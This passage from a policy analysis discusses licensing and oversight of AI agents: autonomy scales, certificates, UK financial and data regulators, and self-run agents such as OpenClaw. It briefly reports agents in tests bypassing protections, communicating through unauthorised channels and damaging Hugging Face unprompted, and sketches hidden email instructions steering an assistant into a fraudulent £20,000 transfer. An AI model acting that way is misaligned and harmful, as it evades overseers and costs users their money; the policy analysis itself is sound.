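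Each of their five levels is named after the user's role. The last column applies the levels to the ticket-buying agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Buying a ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and asks for help when needed | The customer searches for trains, and the agent explains the fares |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent fills the basket, and the customer changes the seats and pays |
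| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but may be unable to take over directly | The agent asks whether price or speed matters more, then books |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, removes obstacles and signs off important actions | The agent chooses a train and asks only for approval to pay |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent chooses and pays, and the customer finds the ticket in the log |

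Suppose the travel firm sells the same agent to two customers, with the same model, tools and payment card. A retired couple uses the default setting, in which the agent drafts an itinerary, they edit it, and they can take over the browser at any moment, so their agent is at Level 2. A consulting firm switches on automatic booking for its staff and leaves its travel manager with only a log and an off-switch, so its agent is at Level 5. A regulator could not determine which level a particular customer was using by testing the model, or even the finished product.

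Feng and colleagues do something similar with a research assistant. They keep its model, tools and computer fixed and ask it each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user plans the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At Level 5 the agent finds the data, analyses it and delivers a finished report. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers need not increase it just because a model has become more capable.

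*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea inside organisations. Its "Allowed Autonomy Level" describes what an organisation authorises an agent to do in deployment, regardless of what the agent is technically able to do. A licence based on autonomy would need a similar definition of what is permitted. The licence could cover each deployment separately, or it could cover the product and forbid the developer from offering settings above a certain level.

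An agent's level is an imperfect guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues worry that users at Level 4 will approve requests without reading them. They also point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to start earning money poses similar risks to one that needs none. Requiring a licence only at Level 5 would therefore tempt developers to avoid the requirement by adding an approval button that hurried customers would press every time.

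### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" rather than a licence. The certificate is a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given set of components and in a given environment. A government agency, a non-profit organisation such as METR or a private company could issue it.

The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate along with the agent's other details, much like an agent card. This would help people who combine agents from several companies. A group of only Level 1 agents would wait forever for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents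 might be hard to steer or audit.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it fails, a person or another AI helps a little more in each round until it passes. For example, if the pass mark is 90%, an agent that scores 71% alone, 84% with someone to give approvals, and 93% with someone to give advice would be at Level 3.

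This test partly undermines the distinction it is meant to support. If the developer installed a better model and the agent then scored 92% alone, the test would put it at Level 5, even if the rules for when it should consult the user stayed the same. The test does detect some design choices, since an agent that must wait for approval would get stuck in the first round. But a low result can mean either that the agent is designed to consult the user or that it is bad at the task. An issuer would probably also need to check the scaffolding for rules that require the agent to stop and ask.

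A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, because the agent may then need its user at different points. If a company added a tool every two weeks and each review took 30 days, one year's updates would need 780 days of reviews. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor changes. Someone would have to decide which changes are minor, and the amount of code may be a poor guide, since a tool for making payments might take only a few lines.

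The certificate would become a licence if the law banned agents without one. Even then, it would not show that an agent was safe, because an agent can reliably ask for permission and still recommend bad purchases.

### The comparison with self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a working model for licensing autonomous machines. Under the Act, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it may drive itself on the roads, and companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge inside need a separate licence. While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives. Under a 2018 Act, insurers pay victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

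*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, applies this approach to AI agents and focuses mainly on liability. It proposes its own five levels, based on the range of an agent's tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools. Users would carry most of the responsibility at the lower levels, with more of it shifting to developers at the higher ones. This should encourage developers to build in controls, such as approval steps for payments, to keep their agents at a lower level.

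The British law also suggests that an authority could approve the ticket-buying agent as a product and separately license the travel firm to run it. The firm would not need a new operating licence for every software update, and the authority could punish a careless firm without banning a sound product.

Interface acknowledges several problems with the comparison:

- A road is a complicated place, but driving is a bounded task. Agents can do almost any task that people do on a computer.
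- Vehicles pose an obvious and direct risk to life, which most agents do not.
- There is no authorisation scheme for agents, so a user has no official assurance that an agent is safe and must take more care in choosing one.
- When Interface published its paper in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the law worked.

For licensing, it probably matters most that driving is a bounded task. A person can control only a few things in a car, namely steering, accelerating and braking, and Interface asks whether anyone could draw up an equivalent list for agents. Assessors can also apply the standard in British law that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They can test a car on the kinds of road it will use, but cannot test an agent with every tool its customers may later connect.

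Like Kolt, Interface warns against always reducing liability as control decreases, and it wants both users and developers to keep some responsibility. It leaves open whether Level 5 agents should need authorisation in certain high-risk or open-ended settings.

### An "AI driver's licence" for users

Some advocates want people who use advanced AI systems to hold a licence that, like a driving licence, tests the user rather than the system. In one version, users would take a course of roughly five to twelve hours on safety and ethics and pass an exam. Companies would have to check customers' licences before giving them access. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would enforce the rules.

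Requiring users to take a course and pass an exam could reduce careless use. An employee who had taken the course might know not to connect an agent to the company's whole payment system. The requirement would do little to stop fraudsters, who could pass the same exam, and nothing to make the agent itself more reliable. If 10 million people each took an eight-hour course, it would also take up 80 million hours of their time.

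A user licence makes the most sense at Levels 1 and 2, where the user directs much of the work. It makes little sense at Level 5, where the user is more like a passenger than a driver. The British law instead moves responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to the company behind the vehicle once the vehicle drives itself.

The Passport focuses more narrowly on the skills of the doctors, engineers and compliance officers who would approve dangerous actions. Many of these people already need professional qualifications. They would still need training in how agents fail, but there are far fewer of them than users.

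### Early arguments against licensing

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, replied in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC issues and oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, and Wheeler thinks they have protected the interests of licence holders better than those of the public. In his experience, licences kept out competitors, discouraged innovation and gave established companies the economic and political power to weaken their licence conditions.

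The comparison with radio overstates the problem in one respect. A radio licence has to exclude others because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but an authority could license any number of AI agents, as it can with drivers. Wheeler himself notes that AI algorithms are not scarce like the airwaves.

Fixed costs could still protect large companies from smaller competitors. If approval cost $100,000, a firm with five million customers would pay two cents per customer, while a firm with 2,000 customers would pay $50. An authority could charge small firms less, but they would still have to prepare the evidence for approval. This objection is more convincing against licensing every agent than against licensing a few dangerous uses.

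Wheeler also doubts that licences would reach everyone. At the FCC he dealt with pirate radio stations, including one made from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" too, because people can download open models and modify them without permission. A licence could still matter where an agent needs something from a regulated business. A bank, for example, could demand proof of a licence before opening an account for an agent to use. Licensing would also burden hobbyists who intend no harm.

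Wheeler wants a specialised federal agency and universal standards for the effects of AI instead of licences. His example is a talking Tickle Me Elmo doll, which had to meet FCC criteria because it emitted a weak radio signal. The FCC regulated the signal, not the toy's design. This is a good model for an agent rule, but if a product has to pass a test before sale, the rule is close to a licence. Wheeler's real objection seems to be to privileges for a few large companies.

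Guha and colleagues raised practical problems with licensing in 2023, including the time needed to set up an agency and the burden on small developers. They also warned that a single powerful AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. For example, an agent that recommends medicines and charges a patient's card might have to satisfy health, financial and AI authorities with different rules.

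Their longer article adds that a licence can target the wrong thing. When people feared that chatbots would help terrorists make biological weapons, Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers to those in a widely reported study of chatbots. They suggested that controlling laboratories or suppliers of materials might work better than controlling models. By the same reasoning, a bank limit on the travel firm's card might prevent more harm than a federal review of the firm's agent.

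### Unclear levels and untested standards

More autonomy scales have appeared since these early criticisms. Feng and colleagues would put a ticket-buying agent that asks only before it pays at Level 4 out of five. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has levels from A0 to A4 and puts an agent that may take consequential actions only after human approval at A2. A law that required a licence "from level 4" would therefore cover the ticket-buying agent on the first scale and exempt it on the second. The 2026 paper states that its levels are not universal.

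The sources disagree on whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which collects competing definitions and scales, says that none are yet in operation. The AI Agent Index (2025) puts chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5, because users have limited ability to step in while a browser agent is working.

Lawmakers could fix part of this problem by writing a single scale into law. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a step in that direction. It adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It notes that the standard levels of driving automation have given regulators and carmakers a shared reference.

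Even with a shared scale of autonomy, regulators would need a way to test where each agent falls on it. Interface describes realistic benchmarks for autonomy as an open research problem, because the result depends on the agent's tools and how people work with it, as well as its abilities. Few people have the skills to do this testing, and Gardhouse and colleagues already doubt that European authorities have enough staff to enforce the AI Act. Private certifiers could do some of the testing, but the companies they assess would be paying them.

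It might be better to base licensing on what an agent can do without approval instead of on levels of autonomy. A law could require a licence to run an agent that can pay a new recipient more than $10,000 without human confirmation. A bank could check compliance from its own records, and a firm could avoid needing a licence by adding a real approval step. The rule would have loopholes, such as splitting a large payment into several smaller ones, but authorities already look for this when people do it.

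### Whether to wait for better evidence

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, wants policymakers to gather evidence about agents before writing prescriptive rules, and suggests regulatory sandboxes and testbeds. These would help with the lack of a settled test, because an authority could observe how often agents make serious mistakes before deciding what error rate to allow.

Waiting for evidence can become an excuse for never acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a list of milestones that other researchers wanted to reach before further regulation, including a taxonomy of AI risks. It says the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met, and that existing work arguably meets them already. Supporters of a sandbox could answer this objection by setting an end date and deciding in advance which results would lead to a licence.

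The evidence of danger is stronger than it was when Wheeler and Guha's group wrote about large models and possible future disasters. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can do serious damage without anyone telling them to attack. This strengthens the case for some control before agents gain wide access, but it does not show that licensing released products is the right control, because the prototype that did most of the damage was never on sale.

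American policy has so far moved towards powers to intervene after something goes wrong. The June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its own authority. In July, according to Axios, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down systems. This power resembles the suspension power in the Passport, but the bill would not require registration first and would not cover the travel firm.

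Licensing particular activities avoids some of the difficulty, because it does not require a new definition of autonomy. In many countries, for example, a company that manages other people's investments already needs financial authorisation, whether an employee or an AI agent chooses the shares.

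## Financial licences and incident powers for agents in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no licence specifically for AI agents. Its regulators instead apply existing licences for particular activities, most clearly in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which authorises and supervises financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. The paper covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as banks.

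### When a firm needs authorisation

A firm that carries on a regulated activity needs authorisation, even if software performs every step. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money, arranging a loan or making investment decisions. That line is only approximate, because Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, includes financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may need authorisation, and both consist entirely of information.

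The FCA warns companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them from regulation. Parliament defines regulated activities by what a firm does, and the FCA cannot change that definition. Otherwise, a payment company could escape its duties by changing how it describes itself. The FCA says it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation.

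### A savings agent, step by step

Suppose a software company offers an agent that looks for better savings accounts. A customer has £20,000 earning 1% a year, and the agent finds an account that pays 4%, which would earn her £600 more. (The company and figures are invented, and the last column is a rough guide to British rules, not legal advice.)

| What the agent does | Does the company need the FCA's permission? |
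| --- | --- |
| Lists published interest rates | Probably not, though rules on financial promotions may apply if it urges customers to open a particular account |
| Reads her balances at several banks | Probably, because gathering data from a customer's payment accounts is a regulated service |
| Recommends the 4% account | Generally not for an ordinary savings account, but probably yes if it recommends an investment fund |
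| Sends the instruction to move £20,000 | Probably, because starting a payment from an account at another bank is a payment service |

The last step, transferring the money, is the clearest case. If the agent only shows the customer the new account and she makes the transfer in her bank's app, the company can argue that it only supplies information. That argument is much weaker if the agent sends the instruction. If the money passes through the company's own account, the company probably needs a permission with stricter requirements. But the company may need approval even before the agent moves any money, because it has to read her balances to know how much she can save.

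A company also has to repeat this assessment when it adds features. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that need authorisation. If the savings company launched a comparison tool in January and added a "switch for me" button in June, it would need its permission by June.

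A general assistant that can control a browser is a harder case. Its developer may never have added a savings feature, but a customer can log in to her bank and tell the assistant to move the money. The developer might be providing a payment service, or the customer might be making a payment with a tool, as she does with an ordinary browser. The FCA tells companies to look at what their agents actually do, so a disclaimer should protect them less than it would under the EU's AI Act, which classifies a system by its intended purpose. Albu reports that the FCA accepts these questions can be complex, especially where a language model draws on personal context.

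### What authorised firms have to do

An authorised firm remains responsible for its agent even if another company built it, and the firm's senior managers are accountable for the agent. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The existing Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. If the savings agent locked up a customer's £20,000 for a year after she had told it she was about to buy a house, the firm would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

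These duties overlap with the proposals for monitoring and logs, but they let the firm decide more of the details. The FCA prefers rules about outcomes to detailed instructions and does not plan extra regulations for AI. This lets firms adapt quickly, though two firms might keep very different records of the same kind of agent.

The FCA also wants banks that receive instructions from other companies' agents to work out how they would recognise an agent, what its customer has consented to and what it may do, and to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders. A reliable agent identifier would make these questions much easier to answer, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the UK does not currently define agent identity. *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance that the FCA published in July, discusses separate identities for the agent and the person behind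 it. It warns that the market may produce several standards that do not work together.

Current security checks don't fill this gap. Under British payment rules, a customer often has to prove who she is in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to her phone. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons point out that these checks are designed on the assumption that a human is making the payment. If the savings agent has her password and access to the codes, it can pass the check, and the bank doesn't learn whether she wanted this transfer.

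Pinsent Masons also find it unclear who pays when an agent makes a mistake or falls for a fraud. It could be the customer, the developer, the payment company or the business that received the money. The FCA advises consumers to find out beforehand what protection they have, and says they can restrict an agent's authority by approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. With a limit of £1,000, the savings agent would have to ask before moving the £20,000.

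### Advice from unlicensed chatbots

A licence to move money does not cover the conversation that led the customer to move it. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Fatchett (2026) disputes this but accepts that there are real legal complications.

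Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that roughly nine million British adults ask AI applications financial questions, and only about two in five of them correctly identify the protection they have. A human adviser normally needs authorisation to recommend a particular investment fund, and the customer has a formal route for complaints. A customer who gets the same recommendation from a chatbot may have neither protection. The difference is also unfair to authorised firms, which have to pay to comply with the rules.

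Requiring authorisation for every such answer would also have drawbacks, because it might take free help away from people who would never have paid an adviser. According to *The Mills Review*, only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. If a third of that money earned two percentage points more, savers would gain £2 billion a year.

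The review does not settle the matter. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists among its recommendations that the authorities consider whether the boundaries of regulation remain appropriate as agents develop. About one in five British adults may be willing to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set, so the savings agent could have many customers.

### The four regulators' statement and letter

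The savings agent would also fall under regulators outside finance. The FCA works with three of them through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Information Commission, known as the ICO, enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. On 30 October the four regulators issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they will work together as use grows.

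The law firm Ashurst warns that an agent which retrieves information from several websites and presents it to the user could count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, such as fraud. A savings agent that collects rates from 40 banks' websites could fit that description, so Ofcom's rules might apply at the first step in the table, before the agent needs anything from the FCA.

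On 16 November the regulators followed the statement with a letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers, which the DRCF (2026) published. The letter describes their joint work and what they expect of companies that bring personal agents to market. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The regulators ask companies to approach them before launch, but they do not impose a new duty to register.

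Loosemore thinks the government should publish its own position. The regulators mostly protect consumers, but agents will also use public services on people's behalf. An agent that makes a mistake in a benefits claim could leave someone without money for food, which a refund would not adequately remedy. He worries that if the government waits, large technology companies will set the terms on which agents deal with public services.

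### The data protection enquiries

The ICO had begun to look at agents before they reached the public. On 8 October it announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, about recent tests of agents. According to *AI agents* (Neely, 2026), reports had described agents bypassing protections, using unauthorised channels to communicate and reaching outside systems. The enquiries were continuing, and the ICO had not found anyone in breach of the law.

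Licences for released products would not apply to internal tests, including those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But existing data protection law can apply to a test if the agents handle personal data, for instance by copying customers' records from a system they have broken into. It gives the ICO much less power over an agent that damages a system without handling personal data.

Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO reported that ten large developers had changed their data practices or promised to. But it acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government.

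At the same time it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to inform guidance and a statutory code. The code could settle questions that the 2024 visibility proposal left open, such as how long a company may keep an agent's logs when they contain details about people who never chose to use the agent.

### New powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Licences and data protection law depend on what a company does with money or personal data, while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill focuses on services the country relies on, such as energy, transport and data centres. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would require operators of these services to notify a regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to report fully within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act usually allows 15 days to report a serious incident.

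In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause on AI companies. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would leave the government largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company, test the company's products itself or order the developer to test them. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply. The article is an opinion piece that opposes the way the government introduced the clause.

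The clause would reach developers through their customers. In Smith's reading, if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. If an attacker hijacked an agent that an energy company used to schedule repairs and shut down a control system, the company would have to report the incident because of the damage to its service, whatever the cause. If the fault lay in the model, ministers could then examine its developer too, even if it were based in California.

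A power to inspect would fill a gap that the Hugging Face investigation exposed. METR could examine OpenAI's records only by invitation and within limits that OpenAI set, whereas a government inspector with legal powers would not need an invitation. However, the travel firm's ticket-buying agent would probably stay outside the clause, since no essential service depends on it. Whether the clause covered an agent would depend less on the agent's autonomy than on the importance of the organisation using it.

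Smith objects to how little time Parliament had to examine the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage at which members could make substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity for either house to examine it. Her objection is strong because the clause gives such wide discretion, and members would have tested the limits on the inspection power in a longer debate. Parliament could reduce the problem by requiring ministers to publish their reasons for each order and by giving companies a right of appeal.

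Smith also fears that developers will delay releasing their models in Britain, which has no general-purpose model developer and needs foreign models for defence as well as commerce. In October, for example, someone used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. She cites research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

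Those figures cover the period before the clause, so they cannot show its effect. If the British share rose to the EU's level, four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. The harm would be modest unless one of them was the model that security teams most needed.

The clause's reach over foreign companies also depends on what ministers can do to one that refuses to obey an order. A developer with staff and customers in London has a lot to lose from sanctions, but a developer with neither could ignore the order, and the government might only be able to stop British operators from using its model.

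### Whether existing law is enough

Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* (2024) that governments can already use laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime to steer developers towards agents that people can properly oversee. For the savings agent, liability for a mistaken transfer would give the company a reason to ask the customer before moving her money. Consumer law would penalise the company for promising the best rate but choosing the bank that paid it commission. Neither requires a legal definition of autonomy, as new licences based on autonomy would.

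The FCA could also act against an unauthorised savings agent immediately, while a new agency would first need staff, powers and rules. The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2025), favours this approach too. It argued that regulators should not add rules or guidance prematurely and should concentrate on points of genuine uncertainty. Its members would bear much of the cost of new rules, but the advice is reasonable where the law is already clear. The law does not seem clear on who is responsible for an agent's mistaken payment.

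The main objection to sector licences is that they leave general-purpose agents without a single supervisor. In March the four regulators published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper on how such systems may develop. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* says that one agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, which exposes gaps that sector regulation was not designed to cover.

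Suppose a general assistant reads a customer's email, and hidden instructions in one message direct it to a fake bank's website. The assistant lists the fake bank among the best savings rates and then transfers £20,000 to it. The ICO would look at the access to her email, Ofcom possibly at the search results, and the FCA at the payment. The CMA might ask whether the assistant's advertising had misled her about its safety. Each regulator could do its job properly and still see only part of the log, and the fault behind all the steps, that the assistant obeys instructions in an email, might fall outside all four remits.

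The forum can help its members share what they know, but it cannot break a deadlock between them (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*). If the FCA wanted the assistant's developer to keep full records in case of complaints and the ICO wanted them deleted sooner, the forum could not impose a decision.

A single regulator for agents would need to understand payments, privacy and online fraud, and could duplicate the work of the other four. A simpler remedy would be to name a lead regulator for each serious incident, with the right to obtain the whole log and share it with the others. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that companies want regulators to coordinate and to adopt rules on outcomes that vary with an agent's level of autonomy. Such rules would require the regulators to agree on how to measure autonomy, which they have not so far had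 to do under existing licences.

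## Open-source builders and agents that people run themselves

Unlike a British firm that offers a savings agent, someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no managers for the FCA to question and no business to lose. Regulators might not know that the agent exists. The best-known agent that people run themselves is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that spread rapidly in early 2026.

### What OpenClaw is and who maintains it

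OpenClaw is scaffolding that can use other companies' models or an open-weight model running on the user's own machine. The user sends it instructions through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it works with their files, accounts and programs. In an example from OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, an agent watches a parent's inbox for school emails and sends a message when homework is due. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a user who planned to give the agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit.

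The developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in Austria. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, he created its page on the code-sharing site GitHub on 24 November 2025. By 30 January, 67 days later, 117,532 accounts had given it a star, GitHub's form of bookmark. A rule that applied only to popular agents would therefore have given him very little time to prepare.

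In February Steinberger joined OpenAI. Its chief executive announced that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation is now an American non-profit. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation names ten paid staff, who work alongside volunteers, and lists OpenAI and the University of Michigan among the donors. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, includes work by 933 people, 569 of them first-time contributors.

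It is hard to tell how many people use OpenClaw. The foundation mentions "4.5 million new claws" a week, which probably means downloads. One person or automated test can download the program many times. Public interest has fallen substantially since its peak in March (Franzen, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*).

OpenClaw takes about five minutes to set up, according to its *Getting started* guide. The user needs Node.js (a free program that runs JavaScript code) and access to a model, for example through an existing login for Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. One command then installs and starts the agent. If the installer finds a working login, the user only has to choose "Quick start", which appears after a line that points to the security guide.

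By default, an OpenClaw agent can run commands on its host computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as intentional, because each installation is meant to serve one person or a team whose members trust each other. The document also warns that people who message the agent can try to trick it into doing harm.

### Who would register, keep logs or hold a licence

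Several parties could take on these duties, but each knows only part of what the agent does or has little reason to cooperate.

| Party | What it can see | What a duty on it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainers | The code they publish | Who runs it, with which permissions, and what others have changed |
| User | The agent's tasks, permissions and records | Users who ignore the rule or delete the records |
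| Model provider | The account, and whatever text the agent sends to the model | Agents that use a local model |
| Compute provider | The customer's account and how much computing power they use | Agents on home computers |
| Bank, shop or other tool provider | Requests to its own service | What the agent does elsewhere, and agents that pass as people |

The maintainers could register OpenClaw as a product, but a victim couldn't use the entry to find out who had run a particular copy. Keeping the entry up to date could also take a lot of work. Before version 2.0, the project published 106 releases in 230 days, so a rule requiring a new filing for each version would have meant filing about every two days.

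Licensing the maintainers would have less effect than licensing a company that hosts its agent. OpenClaw's open-source MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, and GitHub users had made 16,578 copies (forks) by the end of January. These copies would keep working if an authority withdrew the foundation's permission.

A person who runs their own agent is its deployer and usually also its principal, so they are the obvious person to register. Senator Warner's bill takes this approach for agents on the largest platforms, while the EU's AI Act excludes people who use an agent for personal purposes from its definition of deployers.

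Users also control the logs. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the program records when each run and tool action starts and finishes, but never the prompts, the messages or what a tool returned. It keeps these records for 30 days, up to 100,000 of them. An agent that took 2,000 actions a day would generate at least 4,000 records a day and reach that limit within 25 days. The program can also record who started each run, but only if the user turns this on. Users can stop new entries altogether with a single setting, according to OpenClaw's *Audit records*.

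If the person behind the bogus investment fund ran OpenClaw, this log might show that the agent used an email tool at 10:14, but not what it wrote. An investigator would learn more from the conversation transcripts, which the program keeps separately, but the suspect could delete both the transcripts and the log. The OpenClaw project warns that "absence of a row proves nothing" in the log and advises anyone who needs a complete archive to use an external system.

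The model provider may have better evidence. OpenClaw's incognito mode skips the usual transcript, but the provider still receives every message, as Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* points out. The retention rules described earlier determine how long the provider keeps those messages.

This source of evidence also has gaps. Chan and colleagues observe that a user may build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which is significant enough alone to justify special measures. For example, one model could plan the fraud while another wrote friendly emails about investments. If the user runs the model locally, the only records outside their home may be at the bank and the email service.

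### The leverage of compute and tool providers

In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues considered how to extend identifiers, monitoring and logs to agents that run without a separate deployer. They thought two kinds of company could impose conditions on these agents.

The first is compute providers. A user who runs a vast number of agents needs a lot of computing power, and renting it is often cheaper than buying the hardware. If a provider could tell that a large customer was running agents, it might ask for proof that the agents had identifiers or logs.

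This would miss most home users of OpenClaw. When OpenClaw uses a hosted model, the model provider does the heavy computation and the rest can run on an ordinary laptop, so the user may never rent a machine.

Tool providers can reach more of these agents, because agents need other people's services for most of what they do. A bank could refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier, but an agent could then use the bank's website the way a person does. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could try to detect disguised agents with tests similar to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software. For risky actions, a service could require proof of a human's identity.

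Both checks become less reliable as agents improve, since an agent may solve the puzzle or present forged or stolen documents. Identity checks would also affect people who have never used an agent. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of letting people prove they are human without revealing who they are, but leave open how this would work.

They also expect many people who could avoid the official interface to use it anyway, because it is more convenient. That seems right for someone who wants OpenClaw to pay the electricity bill, but it doesn't help with someone who has a reason to hide.

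### The risk of favouring a few certified firms

Strict checks could push people towards a few companies. Suppose the main banks accepted only agents from five certified deployers. Someone who ran OpenClaw with a local model to keep their medical letters private would have to either stop using it for banking or hand their data to one of those five companies.

Chan and colleagues warn that certified deployers might keep excessive logs because a government demanded them or because they had gained too much influence over their regulator. Certified deployers' agents might also serve some people poorly, such as those who need one that works in a language with little training data. If most people relied on a few deployers, a fault at one of them could affect a large part of the economy.

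Relying on compute providers carries similar risks. A few of them dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. A provider with poor security could also expose the data it collected to attackers.

### Free certificates and narrower duties

To reduce these risks, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and open-source software that adds identifiers to self-run agents. Independent bodies would certify the identifiers. They base this approach on Let's Encrypt, a free website certificate service run by a non-profit.

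Let's Encrypt issues website certificates automatically, with no official reading applications. A website's software requests a certificate and receives a random code to publish on the site. Let's Encrypt checks that the code has appeared, which shows that the applicant controls the site, and then signs the site's public key. A similar service could let an OpenClaw user get an identifier without switching to a large company's agent. Chan and colleagues think that financial and technical support for the software would probably be critical.

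However, Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who owns it, so a fraudulent shop can get a certificate too. The same method would let a hotel recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but a court could not use it to find out whom to summon. Somebody would have to check the user's identity for that. Checking a million users at an assumed $2 each would cost $2 million, which banks and payment companies could afford but volunteers probably could not.

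In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers are useful only if other people's systems recognise them. Tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions help the user even if nobody else adopts them. A home user therefore has more reason to add an approval step than an identifier, at least until shops start asking for identifiers.

Mandatory duties could also be narrower. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting them to risky tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, or to businesses above a certain size. Laboratory suppliers could then demand an identifier without recipe websites having to do the same. A size limit would exempt hobbyists but still cover a company with 500 employees that ran OpenClaw. Covering such companies matters more now that OpenClaw 2.0 is aimed partly at businesses, with shared workspaces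 and role-based permissions.

Their other suggestion is that courts and regulators take compliance into account when deciding what a user owes. They compare this to American health privacy rules, under which following recognised standards can reduce a fine. If an agent ordered 40 laptops instead of four, its user might have to pay the seller less if they had kept proper logs. This would reward careful users without banning anyone's agent, but the seller might reasonably object to bearing more of the loss because the buyer kept good records.

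### What open-source builders object to

When OpenClaw announced its foundation, it promised users "your agent, your machine, your rules" and criticised AI that is "locked in someone else's cloud". In February, Steinberger wrote on his blog that the project would remain a place for people who want to own their data. A duty to send activity logs to the maintainers or the government would be hard to reconcile with either statement, though neither was about registers or licences.

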